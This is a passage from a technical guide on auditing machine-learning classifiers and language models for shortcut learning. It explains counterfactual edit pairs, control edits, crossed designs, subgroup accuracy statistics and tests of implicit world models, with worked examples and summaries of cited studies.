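Let $x_i^1$ and $x_i^0$ be the versions of input $i$ with and without the feature, and let $p(x)$ be the probability recorded in step 5. The average effect of the feature over $N$ pairs is

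$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,p(x_i^1) - p(x_i^0)\,\big]$$

This estimates what statisticians call the average treatment effect. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) applies it to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The paper points out that the effect can differ between inputs that have the feature and inputs that lack it. An auditor should therefore report the effect separately for pictures that originally showed water and those that showed land.

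The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model's answer $\hat y$ changes:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y(x_i^1) \neq \hat y(x_i^0)\big]$$

Counting changed predictions is easier to explain, but it misses a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.85. The average effect includes that fall, but changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The same can happen with accuracy. In tests with *perturber* (2026), a tool that makes harmless edits to text, swapping easily confused words left every model's accuracy almost unchanged, even though about fifty of each model's answers changed.

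Suppose an auditor makes 500 pairs from 500 different bird pictures. Changing the type of background flips 180 answers (36%), and the control edit flips 30 (6%). The 95% margin of error on the first figure is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{500}} \approx 0.042$$

or about 4 percentage points. At most 30 of the 180 pictures can also have flipped under the control edit. In at least 150, or 30% of the sample, the answer therefore changed when land replaced water or water replaced land, but not when one stretch of ocean or forest replaced another.

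This is good evidence that the classifier relies on the type of background in pictures like these, as long as the changed answers mostly match the new background. If 170 of the 180 changed answers do, the shortcut explains them well. If only 95 do, the edits are probably disturbing the classifier in some other way.

The background may also affect the other 64% of pictures by changing the probability without flipping the answer. The 36% flip rate is not a forecast of the error rate in use. Its margin of 4 points covers only chance in the choice of pictures, not faults in the edits, and it assumes 500 separate pictures. If the 500 pairs instead came from 50 birds with ten backgrounds each, and all ten pairs for a bird behaved alike, the margin would be about 13 points. Even if no answer had flipped in 500 separate pairs, the true flip rate could be as high as 0.6%.

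### What the control edits are for

Without the control edits, the auditor could not interpret the 180 flips, because some models change their answers after almost any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead reworded one sentence and kept its meaning, the model changed 14.1% of its answers, a difference of about seven questions. The 14.9% alone therefore does not show that the model depends on gender.

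They attribute the problem to the fact that changing the gender in a sentence also changes its words, and the model may react to the words. They therefore compare the gender swap with a paraphrase of the same size. A language model rewrites the prompt so that the share of altered tokens (words or pieces of words) is within half a percentage point of the share that the gender swap altered. For each question, they measure how far each edit moves the tested model's output probabilities, and they test whether the gender swap moves them further on average. Measures that used the probabilities were far more sensitive than flip rates.

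An earlier study had reported that medical language models were sensitive to patients' gender and to the style of the text, but only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant once a baseline was added. Even with these controls, Yang and colleagues found a small but clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

A model can still be biased by gender when a gender swap flips its recommendations as often as rewording does. The flips after a gender swap might all go towards less treatment, while those after rewording go both ways. Yang and colleagues therefore also estimate the direction of the effect, using a regression that codes the two directions of the swap as $+1$ and $-1$.

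Smaller substitutions can also serve as controls. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) swaps "said" for "stated" and "Monday" for "Tuesday" to measure how often a model changes its answer when the edit should not matter.

### Crossed designs

Sometimes an auditor can recombine existing parts instead of editing them. If task A always came with cue A in training, and task B with cue B, a crossed design tests task A with cue B and task B with cue A. Every part appeared in training, so only the combinations are new to the model.

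Let $r_{TZ}$ be the share of trials in which a model carries out task A when the instruction is $T$ and the cue is $Z$. The effects of the cue and the instruction are

$$E_{\text{cue}} = \tfrac12\big[(r_{AA} - r_{AB}) + (r_{BA} - r_{BB})\big], \qquad E_{\text{instr}} = \tfrac12\big[(r_{AA} - r_{BA}) + (r_{AB} - r_{BB})\big]$$

The effects of the instruction and the cue add up to $r_{AA} - r_{BB}$, and this sum is all we can measure from the training combinations. It equals 1 both for a model that follows only the instruction and for a model that follows only the cue. With the crossed trials, we can measure each effect separately.

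Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, applied this design to robots. Their policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In the first experiment, a simulated robot had to pick up a bowl from one of two places, and in training each task had its own camera angle. A crossed trial gave the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other. The researchers counted a trial as following the cue if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl position. The results for the largest difference in camera angle, averaged over three training runs, were:

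| Policy | Success on training combinations | Success on crossed trials | Followed the cue on crossed trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| $\pi_0$ | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 66% | 0% | 100% |

SmolVLA and $\pi_0$ both fail on crossed trials, but only $\pi_0$ shows the shortcut, because it competently carries out the wrong task while SmolVLA mostly carries out neither. These failures can be distinguished because a robot can do something other than the two tasks. In a two-class problem, every wrong answer on a crossed input is also the shortcut's answer, so the auditor has to look for accuracy well below chance. A model that is merely confused should get about half the answers right.

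The pattern was similar in a second simulator, where the background colour was correlated with the side on which the robot had to place a block. Four of the five policies followed the background in every crossed trial. Gerigk and colleagues also tested a physical robot that placed a cup on the left or right. When the cup's colour was the only cue, SmolVLA-V1 followed it in 17.5% of the crossed trials. When a blue towel in the background was also correlated with one side in training, the policy followed the cues in all 40 crossed trials. Each condition used a single training run, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

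The same experiments separate what a model encodes from what it relies on. The researchers retrained the policies with an extra objective. A small classifier tried to identify the task from the image features, and training continually shifted those features to make it fail. In the first simulator, $\pi_0$ went from following the cue in 99% of crossed trials to 0%, and its success rose from 0% to 48%. Yet linear probes fitted afterwards could still consistently identify the task from the image features. (The repair may work less well elsewhere, because the researchers chose its strength partly by its success on crossed trials, and one of the three $\pi_{0.5}$ runs kept the shortcut.)

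Geometry did detect the shortcut once the researchers measured it on crossed inputs. Let $h(x)$ be the final-layer representation from which the policy computes its movements. Let $c_{\text{task}}$ be the average representation for the training combination with the same instruction as $x$, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ the average for the one with the same cue. Their "action margin" is

$$m(x) = \frac{\lVert h(x) - c_{\text{task}} \rVert - \lVert h(x) - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert}$$

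The measure lies between $-1$ and $1$, and is positive when a crossed input falls closer to the cue's average. Over 21 combinations of policy and camera angle, it had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the share of trials in which the policy followed the cue, and computing it required only the first image of each trial. This is the same check as finding which cluster each conflicting bird picture falls into. So far, the measure has worked on pairs of tasks with a known cue.

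### Sentence patterns and subject areas

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) used crossing to test whether language models associate a prompt's grammar with its subject area. They took pairs such as Paris and France from a database of facts and gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern (a sequence of parts of speech). Facts about countries, for instance, took the form "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They then fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 such sentences and had it complete new ones.

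The test crossed each pair with patterns from other types of fact, and varied the wording of every pattern. Some versions used synonyms, some antonyms, and some random words with the same parts of speech. A paraphrase kept the meaning but changed the pattern. For the version of the model with 13 billion parameters, the share of correct completions was:

| Wording | Pattern from the same type of fact | Pattern from another type |
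|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

Smaller versions of the model showed a similar drop. With the training wording, accuracy fell from 93% to 42% at 1 billion parameters and from 92% to 51% at 7 billion.

The drop is solid evidence that the completions depend on the pattern, but it is less clear that this dependence is a mistake. Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote sentences that state only that two things are related, so the pattern was also the best hint about which relation they meant. For example, the United Kingdom has a "fundamental association" with England as well as with London. The antonyms are also a weaker test than they seem, because replacing every word with its opposite can restore the meaning. In the pattern for countries, "to have a fundamental association"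 became "to lack a superficial detachment", which means nearly the same thing.

For models that others had trained, the prompt templates came from FlanV2, a public collection of training tasks. A template counted as familiar for an example if the model answered correctly with the template's original wording, and as crossed if it did not. With synonyms in the templates, accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets fell from 85% on familiar templates to 48% on crossed ones for OLMo 2 7B, from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 44% for GPT-4o mini. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

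These figures need more caution than those from the planted patterns. Sorting templates by whether the model succeeds with them would produce a gap even if the templates differed only in clarity. Only OLMo 2 is known to have trained on these tasks, and the study included no reasoning models. Shaib and colleagues also report that a model's dependence on sentence patterns can weaken its refusals of harmful requests.

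### Editing the core feature instead

An auditor can also hold the suspected cue fixed and change the core feature. The correct answer then changes, but a model that relies only on the cue keeps its old answer. Language researchers developed this form of the test in 2019 and 2020, mainly for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither.

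McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models judge a hypothesis to be true whenever all its words appear in the premise, a shortcut that Ding and colleagues later measured in 100 copies of BERT. In MNLI, a standard training set, 2,158 examples supported this rule and 261 contradicted it. McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The rule, or a narrower version of it, gives the wrong answer for half of them. Four models, including BERT, were almost always right on the pairs where the rule works. On the rest they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT followed the rule more consistently on some constructions than on others, scoring 0% on one kind and 39% on another.

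In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers to reverse the verdict of real film reviews with as few changes as possible. A small recurrent network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on originals and 55.7% on edited reviews. The same network trained on edited reviews scored 89.1% on edited reviews and 62.5% on originals. The failure in both directions suggests that the edited reviews had cues of their own. When trained on both kinds, the network scored 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on edited reviews.

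In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make such edits for ten datasets. A contrast set is a group of close variants of one test example, most with a different correct answer. Accuracy on the variants was up to 25% lower than on the original tests. Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every variant right. Low consistency alone is not a sign of a shortcut, because a model with 80% accuracy and independent errors would get all of a set of four right only 41% of the time.

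Such tests can also show that a model does not rely on a suspected correlation. In SNLI, another inference dataset, the answer can often be guessed from the hypothesis alone, since words like "sleeping" and "cat" almost never appear in hypotheses that follow from their premise. A model that saw only the hypotheses was right 70% of the time. Many researchers inferred from such results that models trained on the full data ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose 600 examples from SNLI and a related dataset whose answers simple models could guess, mostly without using the context. They then rewrote the context by hand, leaving the rest of the input unchanged, so that the correct answer changed.

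The full model, RoBERTa, was right on 75% to 90% of the edited examples for seven of the eight kinds of change, and on 42% for changes from "neither" to "follows". The model used the premise most of the time, even though a shortcut was available in the training data.

That conclusion doesn't hold for every dataset. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the test by replacing each premise with one from another example chosen at random, which should change the answer to "neither". They looked only at cases where the model's original answer was not "neither". Models trained on RTE, a small inference dataset, changed their answer at least 97% of the time, but those trained on MNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time. In SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, part of the input also revealed a lot about the answer,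 yet models changed their answer after the swap in about 98% of cases. The presence of a correlation in the data was therefore a poor guide to whether a model relied on it.

Ordinary accuracy was also a poor guide to whether a swap would change a model's answers. When Elazar and colleagues put more worked examples in GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy rose, but the share of its MNLI answers that changed after a swap fell from 93% to 62%.

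### Edits that change too much

All these results assume that the edit changes only what it is meant to change. If changing a patient's gender also changes the correct diagnosis, for instance, a flipped prediction is not evidence of a shortcut. Randomly swapping premises failed in this way on SNLI. When Elazar and colleagues inspected 50 swapped pairs, the expected answer was correct in only 70% of them, compared with 92% to 100% in the datasets they kept. SNLI consists of image captions, and two random captions often seem to describe the same man or woman. The remedy is to relabel the edited inputs. Kaushik and colleagues had three other workers check each edited sentence pair and discarded about 9% of the data.

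Relabelling won't reveal smaller side effects that don't change the correct answer. A language model asked to change one thing in a text will often tidy up others. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with film reviews, adding typos only to those that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review to begin with a consonant instead of a vowel, or the reverse. A review with typos had a reward of $-7.6$, and its rewritten version $-5.6$. GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, so the two-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of starting with a vowel.

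Their method, RATE, rewrites the text a second time to restore the original feature, and compares the two rewrites. If $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ is the text $y$ rewritten so that the feature has the value $w$, the effect for a text that originally had the feature is

$$\delta = R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y, 0), 1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y, 0)\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward. The second rewrite also scored $-5.6$, so $\delta$ is zero, as it should be. Across all the reviews, the estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the simple comparison drifted away from it. The method assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score without interacting with the feature. The second assumption is implausible for flips, since a small side effect matters only when the model is near its threshold, so the method is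 better suited to scores than to yes-or-no answers.

### Unnatural inputs

If an auditor covers the background with a grey box, the classifier may react to the box. Deleting the premise from an inference example causes the same problem, so Elazar and colleagues replace it with another real sentence. Replacement is usually safer than removal, but where removal is unavoidable, the choice of filling matters. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) fill masked regions with a mixture of blurred, smoothed and average-coloured versions of the image to avoid introducing new content. They use this for training, but an auditor can adapt the idea by repeating the test with several fillings and trusting only the effects that appear with all of them.

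*iFlip* (2026) checks the fluency of edited sentences by measuring how improbable they are under another language model. McCoy and colleagues avoided implausible sentences, such as one in which a book reads a student, by choosing vocabulary in which each noun was a plausible subject or object of the verbs. Control edits also help. If pasting a gull onto another stretch of ocean leaves the same cut edges as pasting it into a forest, the edges can't explain a difference in the network's response to the two images.

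Some cues cannot be covered. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) planted three kinds of shortcut in pictures of clothes: a coloured patch in a corner, a type of background, and a colour cast over the whole image. They measured reliance on the shortcut by comparing accuracy on inputs that showed only the object with accuracy on inputs that showed only the shortcut. One of the training remedies they tested, showing the network only the object, worked best against the patch and against strongly correlated backgrounds. It worked less well against the colour cast, because the cast also covers the object. An auditor can change such a cue instead of removing it, for example by giving the same picture a red cast and then a blue one.

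Their results are also evidence against relying on a better-looking attribution map instead of editing the input. Training networks so that their attribution maps fell on the object raised the agreement between map and object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy on data with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points.

### Cues that back each other up

A model may use two cues, either of which is enough. Suppose a classifier adds 1 point if the bird looks like a waterbird, 2 if the background is water and 2 if there is a boat, and subtracts the same amounts if the evidence points the other way. Its probability for "waterbird" is $1/(1 + e^{-t})$, where $t$ is the total. For a gull near a boat on the ocean:

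| Edit | Total | Probability of "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.99 |
| Forest replaces the water | 1 | 0.73 |
| A tractor replaces the boat | 1 | 0.73 |
| Both | −3 | 0.05 |

Neither edit alone changes the answer, although the two cues together affect it more than the bird does. The edits do change the probability, which is a warning sign, but they would not if either cue alone were enough to push the probability to its maximum.

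The remedy is to change the cues together, and then to change each one separately in pictures that lack the other. Testing every combination of $k$ cues takes $2^k$ versions of each picture, or 32 for five cues. Changing five cues two at a time takes only ten edits per picture but leaves groups of three untested. Gerigk and colleagues changed the cup's colour and the towel together, which revealed the shortcut but not how much each cue contributed.

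Legitimate cues can also substitute for one another. Chen and colleagues give the example of a swan, which a person can recognise by its head, neck or wings. If hiding the head doesn't change the model's output, the model may still use the head when it is visible.

### Shortcuts that nobody thought to edit

Editing an image's background doesn't show whether a model relies on the length of the caption or the make of the camera. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge a gap of this kind in their test. A model that only checks whether the premise and hypothesis share words would fail on HANS but could score almost perfectly on their test, because a random premise rarely shares many words with the hypothesis.

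The search methods in the previous section can add candidates to the list, and the auditor can then test each with its own pairs. Editing the core feature also gives some protection against cues that nobody has listed. If only the bird changes, a model that relies entirely on the rest of the picture would not change its answer. A correct change of answer therefore shows that the model doesn't rely entirely on cues the edit left alone, at least for that input, though it may still rely on them partly.

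But the edit must not introduce a new cue. To check, Srikanth and Rudinger ran a simple model that uses which words and short phrases occur but little information about how they fit together. It was right on only 16% of their edited SNLI examples and 24% of the others, so vocabulary alone did not reveal the new answers. More generally, Gardner and colleagues note that nobody can label every input close to a test example, so a contrast set can show that a decision rule is wrong but not that it is right.

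## Testing where the correlation no longer holds

Tests on counterfactual pairs can be unreliable if the edits are poor. An auditor can avoid that risk by using real inputs on which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as an unedited photograph of a gull in a forest. If the test set has enough of these examples, the auditor only has to score them separately.

### Accuracy by group

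Suppose a bird classifier labels 10,000 test pictures, of which 2% are conflicting. It gets 95% of the aligned pictures right and 40% of the conflicting ones:

| Group | Pictures | Right answers | Accuracy | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 9,800 | 9,310 | 95% | 0.4 points |
| Conflicting | 200 | 80 | 40% | 7 points |
| All | 10,000 | 9,390 | 93.9% | 0.5 points |

A classifier that got 95% of both groups right would score 95.0% overall, so the entire failure costs only 1.1 points of average accuracy. The margin for the conflicting group is

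$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{200}} \approx 0.068$$

so the true figure probably lies between 33% and 47%. That whole range is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the pictures aren't merely hard. An accuracy of 60% would be more ambiguous. The auditor could then check how a model trained on balanced data does on the same pictures.

Worst-group accuracy can be lower than this 40%, because it is measured separately for each combination of bird and background. Suppose the 200 conflicting pictures are 150 landbirds on water, of which the classifier gets 75 right, and 50 waterbirds on land, of which it gets 5 right. Accuracy on all 200 is still 40%, but worst-group accuracy is 10%.

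### How many conflicting cases are enough

For an accuracy $p$ and a margin $m$, the number of pictures needed in a group is roughly $n = 1.96^2\, p(1-p)/m^2$. At an accuracy of 40%, this gives:

| Conflicting pictures | Margin of error | Size of a random test set with 2% conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19 points | 1,250 |
| 100 | 10 points | 5,000 |
| 200 | 7 points | 10,000 |
| 400 | 5 points | 20,000 |
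| 1,000 | 3 points | 50,000 |

A hundred conflicting pictures are enough to detect a drop in accuracy from 95% to 40%, but detecting a five-point drop takes several hundred. Collecting conflicting pictures on purpose usually takes much less work than enlarging a random sample until it contains enough of them. The auditor can still estimate average accuracy in use by weighting each group's accuracy by how often that group occurs in use.

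The simple margin fails in very small groups. If a model gets ten out of ten pictures right, the formula gives a margin of zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that the usual variance estimate can be much too small in such cases, so that a test based on it finds differences that aren't there. Wilson's interval is a better choice:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

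Here $\hat p$ is the measured accuracy and $z$ is 1.96. For ten correct predictions out of ten, the interval runs from 72% to 100%. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, uses this interval for accuracy and lets the user set a minimum group size.

Measured worst-group accuracy tends to be too low because it is the lowest of several noisy numbers. If a model is right 90% of the time in each of four groups, and the auditor tests 100 pictures per group, the lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 87%. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) describes this effect for methods that output a set of possible labels instead of one. The sets should contain the right label 90% of the time, but on Waterbirds and CelebA the worst group averaged between 85.6% and 88.4%, partly because of this bias. An auditor who picks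 out the worst group after seeing the results should measure it again on fresh data. If the suspected shortcut already determines which groups are conflicting, the auditor doesn't select them by their results.

Searching through many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each subgroup with all the remaining cases and applies a Bonferroni correction, which for 20 comparisons lowers the threshold for each to 0.25%.

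With few test cases, the conclusion can depend on what the auditor assumes by default. Suppose a model gets 17 of 20 conflicting pictures right. The Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 64% to 95%. If the model gets 95% of aligned pictures right, its accuracy on conflicting ones could be about the same or some 30 points lower. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) contrasts an optimist, who assumes a model is fair until the data rule that out, with a pessimist, who assumes it is unfair until the data rule that out. In a very small group, the optimist can hardly ever reject even the hypothesis of perfect fairness. An auditor who reports "no significant difference" on 20 pictures is making the optimist's assumption, perhaps unintentionally.

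Two statistical methods can help when the test sample is small. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. But a shortcut hurts accuracy only for particular combinations of label and spurious feature. A regression that models only their separate effects would miss this pattern, so it needs an interaction term. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) instead generates synthetic test cases and finds that they identify the same weak subgroups as a much larger real sample. Synthetic cases are riskier for testing shortcuts, because a generator trained on few images of gulls in forests may not produce realistic ones.

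Sometimes the data contain no examples of a group. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears against its usual background. If the test data have the same gap, reporting the lowest accuracy among the remaining groups as the worst-group accuracy would be misleading. The auditor has to find or photograph the missing cases, or make them with edited pairs. If neither is possible, the test cannot distinguish the shortcut from the intended rule.

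If a random sample of 10,000 cases has no conflicting ones, their true share in that population is probably below 0.03%, so the shortcut would cause few mistakes there. It could still cause many in other populations.

### Another site, another time, another source

All of this requires knowing which cases conflict with the correlation. When the spurious feature has no labels, an auditor can try the searches for hidden groups described earlier, or test the model on data from somewhere the correlation is unlikely to hold. Surner and colleagues note that diagnostic models have relied on hospital-specific tags on X-rays instead of signs of disease. Testing such a model at a hospital that uses different tags, or none, might reveal the problem even if no one had thought to check the tags.

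A lower score at the new hospital does not reveal its own cause, however. Suppose accuracy falls from 93.9% to 84.0%. Two quite different situations would give the same figure:

| Hospital | Share of conflicting cases | Accuracy on aligned cases | Accuracy on conflicting cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 95% | 40% | 93.9% |
| New, where the tag misleads more often | 20% | 95% | 40% | 84.0% |
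| New, where the scans are harder to read | 2% | 84.9% | 40% | 84.0% |

The new patients may also be younger or less severely ill, and the new doctors may use a different threshold for calling a patient sick. Once an auditor suspects a particular feature, scoring the groups separately, as in the table, can help narrow down the cause. Training a new model on the new hospital's data also helps. If that model doesn't get beyond 84% either, the scans are probably harder to classify or their labels harder to predict.

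A model whose score stays the same on new data may still rely on a spurious correlation. If two hospitals both use portable scanners for their sickest patients, a shortcut based on scanner type would work equally well at both. Later data from the same hospital will reflect even more of the same practices. New data are useful only to the extent that they break the correlation, and the auditor needs some reason to think that they do.

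In games, researchers can make sure that the correlation no longer holds. People who play chess choose moves that are sensible as well as legal, so a model trained on their games may learn what usually comes next without learning the rules. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark for tracking the position on the board, therefore includes a test set of games in which both sides choose legal moves at random, which keeps the rules but removes the habits of human players.

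### Sequence models that seem to know the map

Games like these also make it possible to check what probes suggest about a model. Probes recovered the Othello board almost perfectly from a network trained only on lists of moves. This suggests that the network chooses its moves using a world model, meaning an internal account of the board and its rules, but it could instead rely on a shortcut through a single feature, or on a looser set of heuristics that each work for some positions. The difference between a shortcut and a set of heuristics matters in an audit, because conflicting examples for a shortcut are easy to design once someone has identified the feature, whereas heuristics can fail in cases that nobody would think to test.

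In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with taxi journeys in Manhattan. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on journeys written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". The models never saw the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One training set contained shortest routes, another shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third random walks.

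The models passed the standard checks for having learned the map. The next turn they predicted as most likely was legal almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe identified the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of points.

Checking only whether a model's next move is legal can be a very lenient test. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A model that picks columns at random, with no representation of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. A one-step check also cannot distinguish two positions that differ only in what becomes legal many moves later.

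They therefore compared whole continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, exactly the same directions can follow. If they lead to different places, some list of directions must be possible from one and not the other. This gives two tests:

- **Compression.** Choose two routes to the same place. Generate 30 continuations after the first route, allowing only steps to which the model gives a probability above 1%. Check that the model also allows every step after the second route. A single failure gives the pair a score of 0.
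- **Distinction.** Choose routes to two different places, and find the shortest lists of directions that are legal from the first place but not the second. Recall is the share of these that the model also allows after the first route and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are correct.

| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
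|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A model trained on shortest routes can correctly give a legal but roundabout turn a probability below 1%, and the test then counts this as a failure to learn the street. With simulated traffic, the route so far also carries information about where the traffic is, so different continuations from the same intersection can be sensible. Neither explanation applies to the random-walk model, but its compression score depends on the probability cut-off, rising from 0.16 at 10% to 0.99 at one in a million. At the one-in-a-million cut-off, its distinction recall fell to 0.11, so no cut-off gave it good scores on both tests.

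Detours are a more direct test, since they measure only whether the model can still reach the destination by real streets. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still completed 97% of journeys with half of its turns replaced.

They also drew a map from the random-walk model's routes, and it contained streets with impossible directions. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't explain the result. No single cue explains the failures either. They seem to come from many local heuristics that fit the routes in the training data but don't form a single map.

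The same tests gave a clearer contrast on two existing Othello models, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic ones. Both did similarly well on the standard checks, including probes, but only the synthetic-game model had essentially learned the game. It scored 0.98 on compression, and at least 96% of its games remained valid under every kind of detour. The championship model scored 0.00 on compression, and random detours on 10% of moves left only 5% of its games valid.

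The third application was a seating puzzle for language models of the time, with three people, three seats and clues such as "Person B is two seats away from Person C". GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often accepted another clue after one set and rejected it after the other, so its compression score was only 0.21. The other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53.

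This result is weaker evidence of a faulty world model. Each pair of clue sets came with five further clues, and a disagreement on any one of them gave a score of 0. A model that misjudged 15% of clues at random would score about 0.23. The result shows that the model is inconsistent, but not whether a shortcut, heuristics or random error is the cause.

### Orbits without gravity

A model's answers on its own task may leave its internal rule open, but the way it learns a new task can provide a clue. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call their version of this idea an inductive bias probe. Unlike a linear probe, it doesn't read the activations:

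1. State the suspected world model as a list of states, such as the possible Othello boards.
2. Make up a new task by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled examples and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels.
5. Check whether inputs in the same state usually receive the same prediction, and inputs in different states often receive different ones.

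On Othello, a transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards the same way, while an untrained network scored 0.71. The trained model was more likely to give two different boards the same prediction if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a different type of network, Mamba, to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but kept the legal moves the same.

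This comes close to a shortcut. The set of legal moves is a feature we can name, and it was enough for the training task, but it is a poor substitute for the board in a new task. The transformer had evidently also learned a good deal about the board beyond the next move, because training on Othello games raised its accuracy at telling which colour had more pieces from 75% to 96%.

The best-known experiment in the study concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions of new orbits were nearly perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is an exact fit. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a model that already uses Newton's law,

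$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and $r$ is the distance between them. The predicted forces were poor. A program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions returned a different "law" for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$, in which distance plays no part. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

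The five formulas shouldn't be taken too literally, since a search for a simple formula can return almost anything when none fits. The comparison with the simple predictor is still good evidence that the transformer did not apply Newton's law to the new task. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it behaves as if it had separate heuristics for separate tasks, but they don't identify a single spurious cue that explains those heuristics.

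*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) later traced part of the failure to the way the data were presented. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own arbitrary symbol. The trained network had learned only roughly which bins were neighbours, so it had no reliable distances and could hardly compute a force that depends on them.

Liu and colleagues then trained new models on continuous coordinates. When a model was given the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only the last two, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). They conclude that the first kind of model fits a curve, as Kepler did, and the second computes forces, as Newton did.

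Their evidence comes from linear probes, which test what the models encode rather than what they use. In their data, the force also depends only on the planet's current position, which is part of the input, so recovering it is a modest achievement. Fitting an ellipse is correct for undisturbed orbits and gave the more accurate forecasts, but it would fail if another large body passed close by, so whether it is a shortcut depends on the intended task. As with the new hospital, the failed test showed that something was wrong but not what caused it.

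### Opponents that look for mistakes

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) search for a model's failures instead of relying on random detours. They trained 24 chess models with different data and training objectives, and called a model sound if it never follows a legal sequence of moves with an illegal move. The models trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves in at least 99.7% of test positions, and the best model did so in 99.98%.

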